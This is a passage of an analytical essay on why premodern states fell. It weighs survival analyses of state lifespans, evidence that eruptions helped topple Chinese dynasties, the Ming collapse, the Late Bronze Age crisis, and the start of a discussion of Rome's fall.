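A different approach is to study how long states last. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states across five millennia. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how the risk of death changes with age, and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern was similar in Europe, China and the early Americas. Resilience reports that Seshat's data on 291 societies gave much the same result.

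Anders Sandberg's *The Lifespan of Civilizations* (2023) considers the alternative that collapse is just bad luck. On this view, a state is as likely to end in its first year as in its hundredth. An earlier study of 42 empires found this pattern, according to Resilience.

Suppose that a state suffers one serious shock per decade on average and that each has a 5% chance of ending it. Its risk is then 0.5% a year at any age, and its average lifespan is 200 years. Now imagine a second group of states whose yearly risk climbs steadily from zero at the start to 1% after 200 years, then stays there. The shares still standing would be:

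| Years since founding | Constant risk | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 94% |
| 100 | 61% | 78% |
| 200 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 22% | 14% |

Even if the risk of collapse stayed constant over time, more than a fifth of states would fall within fifty years and more than a fifth would last over three centuries. Luck alone could therefore produce both short-lived kingdoms and very old empires. If it did, it would often be a mistake to look for a special weakness that explains why a particular state fell.

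The larger sample favours rising risk, but it may be missing too many short-lived states, which would make a constant risk look like a rising one. A state that fell after twenty years is less likely to have left good records than one that lasted two centuries, and the two groups differ most in how many states fall early. The levelling off could mean that old states stop getting weaker, or only that the weak ones have already fallen.

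If the rise is real, it fits the idea that stresses build up until a state can no longer absorb an ordinary shock. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, told Washington State University that outside shocks are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. But the analysis measures a state's age, and Scheffer and colleagues can only suggest reasons why age might matter, such as soil loss, inequality and growing complexity.

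The endings they studied also include much more than collapse. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, which documents the main data, dates the end of a state by significant changes in its "form, function, and/or sovereignty". A conquest could therefore count, as could a change of dynasty that left most people's lives much the same. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, has planned to add the immediate cause of each ending and to separate collapses from transformations, conquests and dynastic changes.

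## Has anyone shown that shocks interact, not merely coincide?

The closest attempt is a study of volcanic eruptions and the fall of Chinese dynasties. It provides good evidence that eruptions made dynasties more likely to fall, but it doesn't establish that an eruption and a war did more harm together than they would have separately. Eruptions are a useful test because politics cannot cause them, whereas a badly run state may turn a mild drought into a famine, and a war may result from the weakness it is supposed to explain.

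### Sixty-eight fallen dynasties

A large eruption throws sulphur high into the atmosphere, where it forms a haze that cools the ground and can weaken the summer monsoon. Chinese farmers could therefore lose crops to both cold and drought in the same year. Some of the sulphur later settles on Greenland and Antarctica, leaving a trace in the ice that researchers can date to within about two years. They can also use the amount of sulphate to estimate how much the eruption might have cooled the climate.

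In *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes of Chinese dynastic collapse*, Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021) compared an ice-core record of 156 eruptions between AD 1 and 1915 with the falls of 68 dynasties in roughly the same period. They consulted 56 histories and reference works and used the date most of these gave for each fall. They then looked for eruptions from ten years before that date to two years after it, with the later years allowing for dating errors. In 62 of the 68 cases, they found at least one eruption in this 13-year window.

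That is 91% of the cases, but eruptions were so frequent that most windows would have contained one anyway. The average number in a 13-year window is

13 × 156/1915 ≈ 1.06

If eruptions happen at random, the chance that a window contains at least one is

1 − exp(−1.06) ≈ 65%

We would therefore expect about 44 of 68 randomly chosen dates to have an eruption nearby, give or take four. Only the difference between 44 and the observed 62 is evidence of a link, but it is large. By the same arithmetic, about 1,250 of the 1,915 years had an eruption close enough to count. Dynasties fell at a rate of 5% a year in those years and 0.9% in the rest.

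Gao and colleagues tested the link by scattering the 68 falls at random across the period 10,000 times. Only about five trials had as many eruptions in the windows as the real dates did. Shorter windows also contained more eruptions than expected by chance, but eruptions 11 to 25 years before a fall showed no link with it. A slow trend affecting both eruptions and politics would be unlikely to produce such a sharp cut-off.

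These calculations overstate the certainty if they treat the 68 falls as independent. For example, when China was divided, the kingdom of Min fell in 945 and the Later Jin dynasty in 946. The thirteen-year windows for these two falls share twelve years, and both include a great Icelandic eruption of about 939. But even under a harsh correction that counts the 68 falls as only 20 independent ones, chance would put an eruption near 18 or more of the 20 only about 1% of the time.

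### What counts as a fall

Historians disagree about the dates of 44 of the 68 falls. Most date the end of the Ming dynasty to 1644, when it lost Beijing, but some prefer 1662, when its last serious claimant was executed. A window around 1662 would miss the eruptions of 1637 and 1641. Such errors are more likely to hide a real link than to create a false one, because historians generally chose their dates without using ice-core evidence.

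The choice of dynasties matters more. Gao and colleagues included regional kingdoms and the Xin dynasty, which a Han official founded and which lasted only from AD 9 to 23. They acknowledge that some dynasties gave way to others fairly smoothly, with much of the bureaucracy intact. Many of the 68 falls were therefore changes of regime and would not meet Tainter's definition of collapse. The study is better evidence that eruptions helped topple rulers than that they helped destroy societies.

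Warfare also tended to decline soon after a dynasty fell. Gao and colleagues connect this to the "mandate of heaven", the belief that heaven withdraws support from bad rulers. A new dynasty could claim the mandate simply by winning, which may have helped restore order. If so, replacing the dynasty was sometimes part of the recovery.

### Did eruptions and wars interact?

Gao and colleagues used a record of the number of wars in China each year from 850 to 1911 to test whether the effect of an eruption depended on how troubled a dynasty already was. They treated war as a sign of general stress because it costs money, disrupts farming and spreads disease.

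Twenty-five dynasties fell during those years. Wars had been unusually common before the twelve falls with the fewest eruptions nearby, but much closer to normal before the other thirteen. Across all 25, the correlation between the amount of volcanic sulphate and the number of wars in the previous eleven years was −0.41 (on a scale from −1 to 1), compared with only −0.07 in years when no dynasty fell.

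Gao and colleagues conclude that a small eruption could bring down a dynasty already under stress, while a large one could bring down one that had seemed fairly stable. Francis Ludlow, one of the researchers, told the science magazine Eos that the small eruptions were more or less "a final nail in the coffin" (*Did Volcanoes Accelerate the Fall of Chinese Dynasties*, 2022). The Yuan dynasty fell in 1368 after more warfare than any of the other 24, with no eruption in its window. Min and the Later Jin fell after much less war but a great deal of volcanic sulphate.

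This may look like proof of interaction, but the same pattern would appear if the harms merely added. Imagine 1,000 decades, divided equally among the four possible combinations of war and eruption:

| Kind of decade (250 of each) | Falls if the harms add | Falls if the harms interact |
|---|---|---|
| No war, no eruption | 0 | 0 |
| War only | 10 | 10 |
| Eruption only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 40 |

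If the harms add, 20 of the 30 falls with war also involved an eruption, as did all ten falls without war. If they interact, 40 of the 50 falls with war involved an eruption, as did all ten without. Eruptions are less common among the falls with war in both cases, so a negative correlation cannot show whether the harms add or interact. The correlation arises because a dynasty that fell without a war must have fallen for some other reason. CrisisDB can mislead in the same way.

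A proper test would compare how often dynasties fell in each of the four kinds of decade. With only 25 falls since 850, the answer would be imprecise. Gao and colleagues say it is still an open question how far different stresses compound one another.

The correlation is also somewhat fragile. It was the strongest of twenty, each calculated with a different number of years of warfare, although all twenty were negative. The record includes wars across the whole region, some of which hardly affected the dynasty in question. A dynasty's losing war also counts as earlier stress, even though it was the beginning of the fall.

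Eruptions may also have reduced the number of wars. Yang and Ludlow (2025), in *Climatic and societal impacts of volcanic eruptions in the Western Han Dynasty*, found that between 206 BC and AD 8, wars and rebellions were unusually rare in the year after an eruption, perhaps because the state had fewer resources to fight with. If this also happened later, large eruptions would have reduced the number of wars before a fall and produced a negative correlation by themselves. The near-zero correlation in other years suggests that this did not usually happen after 850.

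### The weak link between eruptions and famine

If eruptions toppled dynasties mainly by ruining harvests, famines should have been more common after eruptions. The evidence for this is inconsistent. Yang and Ludlow found more droughts and locust swarms in the years of eleven eruptions during the Western Han dynasty, but the increases in bad harvests and famines were small enough to be due to chance. Their data included only 26 years of bad harvests and 21 famines, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

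Warren (2026), in *Connecting volcanic climate impacts to famine in China using the REACHES database*, studied thirteen major eruptions between 1440 and 1900 and found more famine afterwards. The increase came in the year of the eruption in northern China, a year later in the south, and one to three years later in the centre. But most of the worst famine years were unrelated to eruptions, and the overall correlation between famine and volcanic activity was very weak at best.

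No dynasty fell soon after some of the largest eruptions, including Tambora in 1815. Eruptions seem to have raised the risk of famine without usually being its main cause. Gao and colleagues' evidence that eruptions and the fall of dynasties are linked is therefore stronger than the evidence for how one led to the other.

### The Ming dynasty's last drought

In 1644 a rebel army under Li Zicheng captured Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule from the city killed himself. The Manchus, from north-east of the Great Wall, soon drove out the rebels and established the Qing dynasty in Beijing. Before its fall, the Ming dynasty had suffered drought, cold, epidemics, rebellion, invasion and a financial crisis. Its collapse is one of the 62 with an eruption close in time, but Gao and colleagues treat it as an outlier because a major eruption in 1641 came when there was already a great deal of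 war.

The drought started long before that eruption. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Coupled Pacific Rim megadroughts*, measured the rings of 91 pine trees near Beijing and found a severe drought from 1628 to 1644, which they attribute mainly to sea temperatures in the Pacific. Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *The spatio-temporal evolution of the Chongzhen drought*, collected 1,802 written reports, which show the drought at its worst in the north in 1640 and easing from 1642. The eruption may have made the last years colder, but the Ming would probably have been in serious trouble without it. Their fall still counts towards the 62.

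The tree rings also record an earlier drought, from 1576 to 1593, which the dynasty survived. It lasted a year longer than the later drought and was almost as dry, averaging 414 mm of precipitation a year compared with 400 mm. The long-term average was 508 mm. An epidemic struck during the first drought too, so drought and disease together were not enough to bring down the Ming in the 1590s.

By the 1640s, the government was much shorter of money. Zheng, Xiao and colleagues (2014) report in *How climate change impacted the collapse of the Ming dynasty* that cold and drought had ruined the farms that fed the army on the northern frontier. Military costs rose from 64% of government spending in 1548–1569 to 76% in 1570–1589. The Manchus declared war in 1618, and the government introduced extra taxes that year and again in 1637 and 1639 to pay for its wars against them and the rebels. By 1639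 these taxes brought in more than regular taxes did in a normal year.

The new taxes fell on farmers who were already losing crops to drought. As more of them became desperate, the rebels gained recruits, and the government needed more money for soldiers. Zheng and colleagues report that the rebel armies were nearly destroyed in 1633 and again in 1638, but recovered both times by recruiting famine victims. This is a clear example of destabilising feedback, although there is stronger evidence that the recruits were hungry than that hunger drove them to join.

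Local records show other ways the shocks affected one another. Around the Yangtze and Huai rivers, droughts in 1629, 1632 and 1636 did not lead to peaks in famine. Chen, Su and colleagues credit relief measures such as free porridge, cheap grain from public stores and tax exemptions. The much more widespread drought of 1640 and 1641 overwhelmed these measures. In Xinzheng, in the northern province of Henan, a chronicler wrote that famine and then plague killed seven people in ten, and that when the wheat ripened in May nobody was left to harvest it. The plague had prolonged the food shortage after the crop recovered, which is direct evidence of interaction, but only for one county.

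The epidemics are hard to measure. SOAS's *Living in Dangerous Times* cites the historian Cao Shuji's estimate that two plague outbreaks killed ten million people in northern China, but also reports that another historian, Dunstan, found no conclusive evidence that the disease was plague. Dysentery and the fevers that often accompany famine probably also killed many people.

Chen, Su and colleagues calculate that drought accounted for about 67% of the variation in famine between places and years. This probably overstates its effect. War, taxes and disease worsened along with the drought, so a calculation that includes only drought attributes to it some of the famine they caused.

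An explanation of the famine also doesn't explain why the dynasty lost its wars. In *The Price of Collapse* (2023), Timothy Brook uses grain prices to argue that cold and drought brought down the Ming. In a 2024 review of the book, Lynn Struve objects that rival armies repeatedly beat the Ming "under exactly the same climatic and crop conditions". Most of the soldiers who conquered China for the Qing were Ming troops who had surrendered. The weather can explain the Ming defeats only if it hurt the Ming more than their enemies.

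Zheng and colleagues offer a partial answer. The drought cut the food supply of government troops and drove hungry people into the rebel armies. This helps explain the rebels' success, but it explains much less about how the Manchus went on to conquer the warm, wet south. For that we probably need to know why Ming armies were so badly led, paid or organised.

### The crisis of the seventeenth century

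Parker (2008), in *Crisis and Catastrophe*, argues that more states, including Ming China, broke down at the same time in the mid-seventeenth century than in any other period, and lists 49 major revolts and revolutions between 1635 and 1666. He regards the changing climate as a necessary condition for this general crisis. In his later book *Global Crisis*, he describes a "fatal synergy" between the cold and the political, economic and demographic weaknesses of the time, in effect claiming that they interacted.

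Parker describes upheavals in eleven states at the start of the article, and all except Ming China still existed in 1700. The survivors were Poland-Lithuania, Spain, the Stuart kingdoms of England, Scotland and Ireland (counted as one state), Russia, France, the Ottoman Empire, Sweden, Denmark, the Dutch Republic and Mughal India, although Spain had lost Portugal and the English had executed one king and later restored his son. Parker chose these states because they were in crisis, so including quieter ones would make survival look even more common.

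Societies that survived could still suffer terribly. The German lands lost between 20% and 45% of their people in the Thirty Years' War and took at least half a century to recover. In many parishes around Paris, almost a quarter of the population disappeared in 1652, during the Fronde revolt. Yet the French monarchy recovered, and Louis XIV became the most powerful king in its history.

Critics also question whether the cold matches the crisis. Dagomar Degroot points out in his 2014 review of *Global Crisis* that much of the northern hemisphere cooled sharply in the late sixteenth century and then warmed slightly in the 1630s, just before the worst of the political turmoil. Settlers around Chesapeake Bay probably had fairly mild weather for most of the century. Parker also says little about the prosperity of the Dutch Republic during its Golden Age.

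Degroot asks why the story does not begin with the serious crises of the late sixteenth century. The historian Michael Marmé makes a similar complaint in the title of his reply to Parker, which *The General Crisis of the Seventeenth Century Revisited* (2008) introduces. He asks whether historians are "Painting Bull's-Eyes around Bullet Holes". A historian who picks the decades with the most revolts and then looks for bad weather will nearly always find some. Gao and colleagues largely avoid this problem by counting every eruption and every fall on their lists over nineteen centuries, including eruptions not followed by a fall.

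### When earlier shocks help

A society that has been through one disaster may be better prepared for the next. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared the rise and fall of prehistoric populations around the world over 30,000 years. Populations that had declined more often were better at withstanding later downturns and recovering from them. Farmers and herders were more prone to downturns than other groups, but also more resilient overall.

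Survivorship bias could explain part of this pattern. A population that died out in its first downturn could not experience more, so populations with many recorded downturns were bound to be among the tougher ones. Prehistoric population estimates are also too coarse to show whether a drought and an epidemic struck in the same year.

The finding is therefore compatible with the idea that a second shock does more damage when it arrives before a society has recovered from the first. People who face a bad harvest every generation or two have time to store more grain, plant different crops or move. The Ming government had to deal with drought, rebels and invaders in the same decade, while still paying for the previous decade's wars.

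## What ended the Bronze Age palace states around 1200 BC?

Several regional crises, only some of which we can connect, probably ended these states over about a century. A rare three-year drought may well have helped bring down the Hittite Empire, and raiders attacked the Syrian coast while some of its defenders were away. Archaeologists cannot put the key events in order, so they cannot confirm the popular story that each kingdom's fall caused the next. Several neighbouring states survived, and some prospered.

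In the thirteenth century BC, a few wealthy states dominated the eastern Mediterranean. Mycenaean kings ruled small kingdoms in Greece from palaces such as Mycenae, Tiryns and Pylos. The Hittites governed northern Syria and most of what is now Turkey from their capital at Hattusa. Egypt controlled much of Canaan. Between these powers lay Cyprus, which exported copper, and Ugarit, a rich Syrian port whose king owed allegiance to the Hittites. They had all traded with one another for about three centuries, partly because bronze requires both copper and tin, which rarely occur in the same place. Their rulers also exchanged letters and, in emergencies, sometimes sent grain or promised troops.

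### What fell, and when

By about 1200 BC, most of the Greek palaces were in ruins. The Greeks lost their kings, their central administration and the palace clerks' script, Linear B. Their foreign trade also dwindled. The Hittite state and its cuneiform writing disappeared from Anatolia, the Asian part of Turkey. Ugarit burned, and no city was ever built there again. By Tainter's definition, both the Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece and the Hittite Empire collapsed.

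These losses took longer than "around 1200 BC" suggests. Knapp and Manning (2016) review the evidence for the whole region in *Crisis in Context*. Qatna, in inland Syria, lost its royal palace in about 1340 BC, while the destruction of Lachish, in Canaan, may date from about 1130. Cypriots abandoned their towns at various times over 100 to 150 years. Stockhammer (2024) writes in *The Collapse of the Mycenaean Palaces Revisited* that Tiryns was already changing in the second half of the thirteenth century, and concludes that the palace system took about fifty years to break down.

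Some of the destruction attributed to this period never happened. In 1993 the historian Robert Drews listed 47 sites that he thought had fallen within about fifty years. The archaeologist Jesse Millek later checked 153 destructions that scholars had dated to around 1200 BC and rejected 94 of them (61%) because the date was wrong, the evidence was thin or there had been no destruction. The remaining 59 are still a large number, but Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, points out that almost all the evidence is archaeological, and archaeologists can often tell from a burnt building what happened but not why.

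### Drought and hunger

Pollen, cave deposits and seabed sediments suggest that the eastern Mediterranean became drier sometime between the thirteenth and tenth centuries BC. In 2016, however, Knapp and Manning found no climate record from the region with dates reliable to within ten years. A well-known core of mud from the Sea of Galilee had no radiocarbon dates near 1200. The original researchers placed its driest phase between about 1250 and 1100, but Knapp and Manning calculate that it could have fallen anywhere between 1665 and 765.

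*Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Sturt Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) later provided a much better record, based on juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 km west of Hattusa. Junipers grow narrow rings when late spring and summer are dry, which is also bad for wheat. After correcting for the age of the trees, the researchers treated the narrowest 6.25% of rings as a sign of probable crop failure, because a modern weather station nearby records less than 250 mm of rain, the minimum cereals generally need, in 6.25% of years.

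Between 1270 and 1135 BC, such years came in a row only once, from 1198 to 1196, give or take three years. Carbon isotopes from four of the trees also indicate a long dry spell from about 1232 to 1192.

The Hittites stored grain to cope with a bad harvest, but three in a row could have emptied the stores. Hattusa was far from the sea, and carrying enough grain overland to feed the region would have been impractical. The state also depended on cereals for taxes, so a long famine would have left it less able to feed its soldiers.

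The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The rings from Gordion include three runs of three very dry years between 1497 and 797 BC. The Hittite Empire fell at some point between about 1207, when its last known king took the throne, and 1177, the later of two possible dates for an Egyptian inscription that lists it among the fallen. The chance that a random thirty-year period would contain one of these runs is about

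1 − exp(−30 × 3/701) ≈ 12%

The Hittite kingdom had survived an earlier run of three dry years, from 1494 to 1492 BC, and lasted almost three more centuries. Three dry years were therefore not enough to bring down a Hittite state in just any condition.

Manning and colleagues conclude that the drought contributed to the collapse but acknowledge that they cannot establish direct causation. Archaeologists now think that the royal administration emptied Hattusa and left, and that the city burned only later, although they once thought attackers had sacked it. Hunger might explain the departure, but so might a struggle for the throne. Guy Middleton observes that conflict was nothing new for the Hittites and suspects the cause was something "historically specific (and perhaps never recoverable)".

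Newer work adds detail about the climate but does not settle its effects. According to Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations* (2026), the region's worst droughts came when natural climate cycles of different lengths coincided. This does not make the collapse more compound, because a drought with several causes is still one shock. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience*, a 2026 study of northern Greece, emphasises that the effects of drought, cold and unpredictable seasons varied from place to place.

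Royal letters provide more direct evidence of hunger. The Hittite queen Puduhepa told Ramesses II of Egypt that there was no grain in her lands. Ramesses's successor, Merneptah, claimed to have sent grain "to keep alive the land of Hatti". A Hittite king rebuked the king of Ugarit for failing to provide a ship for 2,000 measures of grain, and called the shipment a matter of life or death.

But several of these letters are too early to describe the drought of the 1190s. In Knapp and Manning's chronology, Ramesses II died in 1224, so Puduhepa wrote to him at least 25 years before the drought. Of nine texts about famine or grain shortages in Hittite lands, Manning and colleagues can date only two to the end of the thirteenth century.

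The archaeologist Cyprian Broodbank thinks historians have misread the letters. He sees them as the first records of people shipping grain in bulk over long distances, and so as a sign of strength. Both readings could be right, because imports would have helped the Hittites survive ordinary shortages while making them more vulnerable if the ships stopped coming.

### Earthquakes

In 2000 the geophysicist Amos Nur and the archaeologist Eric Cline proposed that an "earthquake storm" had struck the region between about 1225 and 1175 BC. A large earthquake can weaken other parts of a fault, which then give way days, months or years later. Nur and Cline cited damage at Mycenae, Tiryns, Troy, Ugarit and other sites.

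Earthquakes certainly happen there, but subsidence, poor construction and enemy attacks can leave similar ruins. Critics add that no document from the period mentions a major earthquake, and that destruction in the Levant, the eastern coast of the Mediterranean, continued until about 1100 BC. Protothema's *Mycenaean civilisation might have collapsed due to uprising or invasion* reports a study suggesting that human attackers destroyed the Greek palaces. Nur and Cline themselves did not think that earthquakes alone could have ended whole societies, and people soon reoccupied many of the damaged sites.

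### Raiders from the sea

The best-known explanation is an invasion by the Sea Peoples, a modern name for several groups that fought Egypt. In an inscription at his temple at Medinet Habu, Ramesses III claimed that they had devastated the Hittites, Cyprus and the Syrian city of Carchemish before he defeated them. Egyptian kings used such inscriptions to glorify themselves, and some Egyptologists doubt that there was a great invasion. The inscription is a poor guide to events outside Egypt, since Carchemish later became the centre of a new kingdom, and Knapp and Manning find no archaeological evidence of Sea Peoples on Cyprus.

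The name "Sea Peoples" can cause confusion. Fischer and Bürge (2017) use "Sea Peoples phenomenon" to cover both the attacks described in texts and the effects of the whole turbulent period, from Italy to Egypt. Used this way, the term includes the damage, so it cannot also explain what caused it. Archaeologists have often treated Greek-style pottery as evidence of these migrants' movements, but potters in Cyprus and the Levant made much of it locally. Middleton dismisses the story that Mycenaean migrants became the Philistines as "historical myth".

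The case for raiders is much stronger at Ugarit. Its king complained to the king of Cyprus that seven enemy ships had burned his towns while his army was in Hittite territory and his fleet was off southern Anatolia. A Cypriot official warned Ugarit of twenty more ships. Archaeologists have found destruction debris up to two metres deep at Ugarit, and most scholars accept that the city fell to an attack from the sea.

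The king's letter is also some of the best evidence that two dangers interacted. Ugarit had already committed its forces elsewhere, so a handful of ships could do more harm. But the letter may not describe the city's last days, and the attack could have happened years earlier. The city's excavators thought the clay tablet was still in a kiln when the city fell. Later researchers concluded that the "kiln" was an oven squatters had built in the ruins, and that the tablet had probably fallen from an upper floor in a basket.

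### Revolt against the palaces

The archaeologist Joseph Maran argues that Greek rulers helped to destroy their own kingdoms. After destruction in the mid-thirteenth century, rulers at Tiryns and possibly Mycenae began large building projects. The work may have demanded so much food and labour that villagers and soldiers rebelled. Once the villages failed, the palaces lost their supplies, and fighting could have spread to neighbouring kingdoms.

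Oliver Dickinson objects that builders had finished these projects up to 50 years before the collapse, and he doubts that the burden on villagers was so heavy. Knapp and Manning find Maran's account persuasive but admit that the crucial evidence is missing, because archaeologists know too little about the villages. The Hittites may have had a similar internal weakness. Some inscriptions seem to describe a long struggle for the throne between rulers at Hattusa and their relatives in southern Anatolia, although this interpretation is controversial.

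### Cline's falling dominoes

Cline (2021), in *1177 BC*, combines these causes in what he calls a systems collapse. His argument has four steps:

1. Centuries of trade had made the palace states dependent on one another.
2. Drought, famine, earthquakes, invasions and rebellions then struck within a fairly short period.
3. The states had survived most of these troubles before, but they could not survive several in rapid succession.
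4. The fall of one state deprived others of goods and support, so they fell too, in a "domino effect".

Cline therefore claims both that the shocks interacted and that the failures formed a cascade, much as in models of coupled networks. Knapp and Manning agree that the crisis had many causes. They even suggest that a drier climate could have pushed some overstretched palace states into a downward spiral. Their main objection is that nobody can tell the story of a cascade without knowing which event came first:

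| Event | Precise date proposed (BC) | Dates the evidence allows (BC) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of drought near Tell Tweini, Syria | About 1200 | 1310–1106 |
| Burning of Tell Tweini | 1194–1190 | 1182–1111 |
| Fall of Ugarit | 1193–1186 | 1200–1175 |
| Severe drought at Gordion | 1198–1196 | 1201–1193 |
| Ramesses III's battle with the Sea Peoples | 1177 | 1188 or 1177 |

David Kaniewski and his colleagues dated the start of a drought near Tell Tweini and the fire that burned the town. Their range for the drought has about an 84% chance of including the true date, and their range for the fire about 68%. Even within those ranges, the drought could have begun two centuries before the fire or several decades after it. In *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* (2013), they added a climate record from Cyprus, which had only three radiocarbon dates, and concluded that drought, famine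 and the Sea Peoples' raids were all part of "the same event".

Vague dates also make it easy to assume a link and then find it. Leonard Woolley, who excavated the Syrian city of Alalakh, dated its destruction to the end of the Bronze Age and blamed the Sea Peoples. Later excavators moved the destruction back to about 1300, a century too early for the invasion that Ramesses III described. Knapp and Manning complain that Cline's exact dates rest partly on similar circular reasoning. Cline calls 1177 a convenient shorthand, like AD 476 for the fall of Rome. In *Resilience and Rebirth* (Cline, 2024), he accepts that each region fell at a slightly different time but still places them in the same general period.

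Some of the proposed links nevertheless have direct support. The tree rings and letters together make it likely that dry weather caused food shortages in Anatolia. The Hittite king's rebuke to Ugarit suggests that a failure to send ships made a shortage worse. The letter about the seven raiders shows how commitments abroad could leave a city exposed. All these links involve the Hittites and the Syrian coast, where scribes left archives.

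The link between drought and the Sea Peoples' invasion is conjecture. *The Sea Peoples, from Cuneiform Tablets to Carbon Dating*, an earlier study by Kaniewski's team, presents the invasion as the last step in a long decline that included drought and famine. Hungry people may well have taken to raiding, but Knapp and Manning ask why people fleeing a drought would have settled in Cyprus and the Levant, which include some of the driest land in the region.

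There is even less evidence that the loss of trade brought down the Greek palaces. Imports from Greece and Cyprus stopped reaching parts of the Levant, but this would have happened whether the loss of trade was a cause or a result of the palaces' fall. The Greek palaces fell in about 1200 BC and Ugarit fell between then and 1175 BC, and we cannot tell which, if either, helped bring down the other.

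### Why the neighbours survived

Egypt fought off its attackers but lost its hold on Canaan. Publishers Weekly's review of Cline's later book, *After 1177 B.C*, reports that a weaker Nile flow then damaged the economy and the army, and a period of coups followed. The New Kingdom still lasted until about 1070 BC, more than a century longer than the Hittite Empire. Assyria and Babylonia also held out at first. The Past's *After 1177 BC* reports that when drought, famine and plague eventually reached them, Assyria needed two centuries to recover and Babylonia even longer. These setbacks were much milder than what happened in Greece or central Anatolia.

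The Phoenician cities, on the coast of modern Lebanon, did best of all and came to dominate Mediterranean trade. Hoyer and colleagues list them, along with Egypt, among the societies that survived the climate shift associated with the collapse. But these societies may not have faced the same shocks as the states that collapsed. Archaeologists have found no destruction from this period at Tyre or Sarepta, so the Phoenicians may have escaped attack. Egyptian farmers relied on the Nile, which is fed by rain thousands of kilometres to the south. We can infer little about their harvests, or those in Lebanon, from the drought at Gordion.

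Access to the sea probably helped too, because ships could bring in food that Hattusa could not have obtained by road. But sea access alone was not enough, since Ugarit burned even though it had a busy port and Merneptah had sent it grain during an earlier famine.

The Phoenicians may also have gained from their neighbours' losses. The destruction of Ugarit removed a rival port, and the retreat of Egypt and the Hittites left smaller states freer to trade. If so, the fall of one state sometimes helped another rather than bringing it down.

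Cyprus is a better test of resilience because it suffered more of the damage. Many of its towns were destroyed or abandoned, and it lost important trading partners. But Enkomi, Kition and Palaipaphos survived and became new centres of power. Cypriots kept up their metalworking, building and religious traditions, and later exported iron goods. Knapp and Manning suggest that competitive, independent merchants may have protected the island from the worst effects, whereas the Greek palaces relied on central control. This is plausible, but Cyprus is only one case, and nobody has measured how independent its merchants were before the crisis.

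Part of the Hittite Empire also survived. Carchemish, which had governed Syria on the Hittite king's behalf, became one of several smaller "Neo-Hittite" states after the court abandoned Hattusa. These states were much weaker than the old empire, but their artists and scribes preserved some of its sculpture and writing for centuries.

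## Did cold and plague bring down the Roman Empire?

The great cold and plague of the sixth century came too late to have caused the fall of the western half of the empire. A general named Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476. Volcanic eruptions began to cool the northern hemisphere in 536, and bubonic plague reached the Mediterranean in 541. The eastern half, ruled from Constantinople, suffered both. It lost most of its territory in the seventh century but lasted, with one long interruption, until 1453. Historians disagree about how much plague contributed to these territorial losses, largely because they disagree about how many people it killed.

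### How the west lost its army

After 395, one emperor ruled the western half of the Roman Empire and another ruled the eastern half. Around the end of 406, Vandals, Alans and Suebi crossed the Rhine into Gaul, and by 409 they were in Spain. Goths sacked Rome in 410 and later settled in south-western Gaul. The Vandals then sailed to North Africa and captured Carthage in 439. North Africa had supplied much of the western government's revenue and most of the city of Rome's grain.

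Each lost province made the next loss more likely. The army took the largest share of the budget, so when a province stopped paying taxes, the government could afford fewer soldiers, and the smaller army then lost more provinces. In the mid-440s the emperor Valentinian III imposed a new sales tax and conceded in the same law that he could not feed and clothe even his existing troops. Expeditions to recover Africa failed in 460 and 468. By 476 the western emperor governed little except Italy.

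Nobody has measured how strongly one loss led to another in the fifth century, but geography probably made this destabilising feedback weaker in the east. Goths killed the eastern emperor Valens and destroyed much of his army in 378, and Attila's Huns ravaged the Balkans in the 440s. Neither could easily reach Egypt, Syria or most of Anatolia, so the eastern government could lose battles and still collect the taxes to replace its soldiers.

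### Invasion or civil war?

By 1984, a German classicist had catalogued more than 200 explanations for the fall of Rome. Historians today mainly disagree about whether outsiders broke the western state or moved into one that Romans were already breaking. Peter Heather, who stresses invasion, argues that the Huns drove large, well-armed groups across the frontier within about a generation, and that these groups seized provinces the government could not do without. Guy Halsall instead stresses internal conflict. He argues that Roman factions fighting for the throne neglected the frontiers and recruited barbarian armies against one another, which gave the invaders an opening.

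The choice between the two accounts can depend on a one-year difference in dating. In 406 soldiers in Britain proclaimed a rival emperor, and one of his successors, Constantine III, soon took an army to Gaul. If the Vandals and their allies crossed the Rhine on the last day of 406, the traditional date, the first mutiny came before the invasion. Michael Kulikowski has argued for the last day of 405, in which case the mutinies could have been a response to the invasion.

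The east's survival doesn't settle whether invasion or civil war did more to bring down the west, because the east had both safer provinces and fewer civil wars. On either account, the collapse was compound, because invasion and civil war made each other worse. It can be explained without a drought or an epidemic.

### Harper's case for nature

The best-known argument for a larger environmental role comes from Kyle Harper, a historian at the University of Oklahoma. His 2017 book *The Fate of Rome* covers the period from the prosperous second century to about 650, and he summarises its argument in Smithsonian magazine's *How Climate Change and Plague Helped Bring Down the Roman Empire*. The empire grew during a long spell of warm, wet and stable weather, and its population reached about 75 million. Its crowded cities were unhealthy, and the roads and ships that carried its grain and soldiers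 also carried germs. The climate then worsened as new diseases arrived and the empire's neighbours became more dangerous.

Three pandemics are central to this story. The Antonine Plague, probably smallpox, began in the 160s. The Plague of Cyprian, caused by an unknown germ, spread in the middle of the third century. The Justinianic Plague, named after the emperor, began in 541 and returned in waves for two centuries.

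Harper's clearest claim about interacting shocks, in *The Environmental Fall of the Roman Empire* (2016), concerns the third century. He infers from papyri that the Nile failed to flood properly in 244 and 246. An Egyptian official ordered a register of all private grain, and the government bought wheat at startlingly high prices. Plague had reached Alexandria by 249 and Rome by 251, while invaders plundered the interior and generals fought for the throne. Rome had coped with each of these troubles before, but Harper argues that because they were severe and struck together in the 250s, they pushed the empire past its limits and set off "cascading change".

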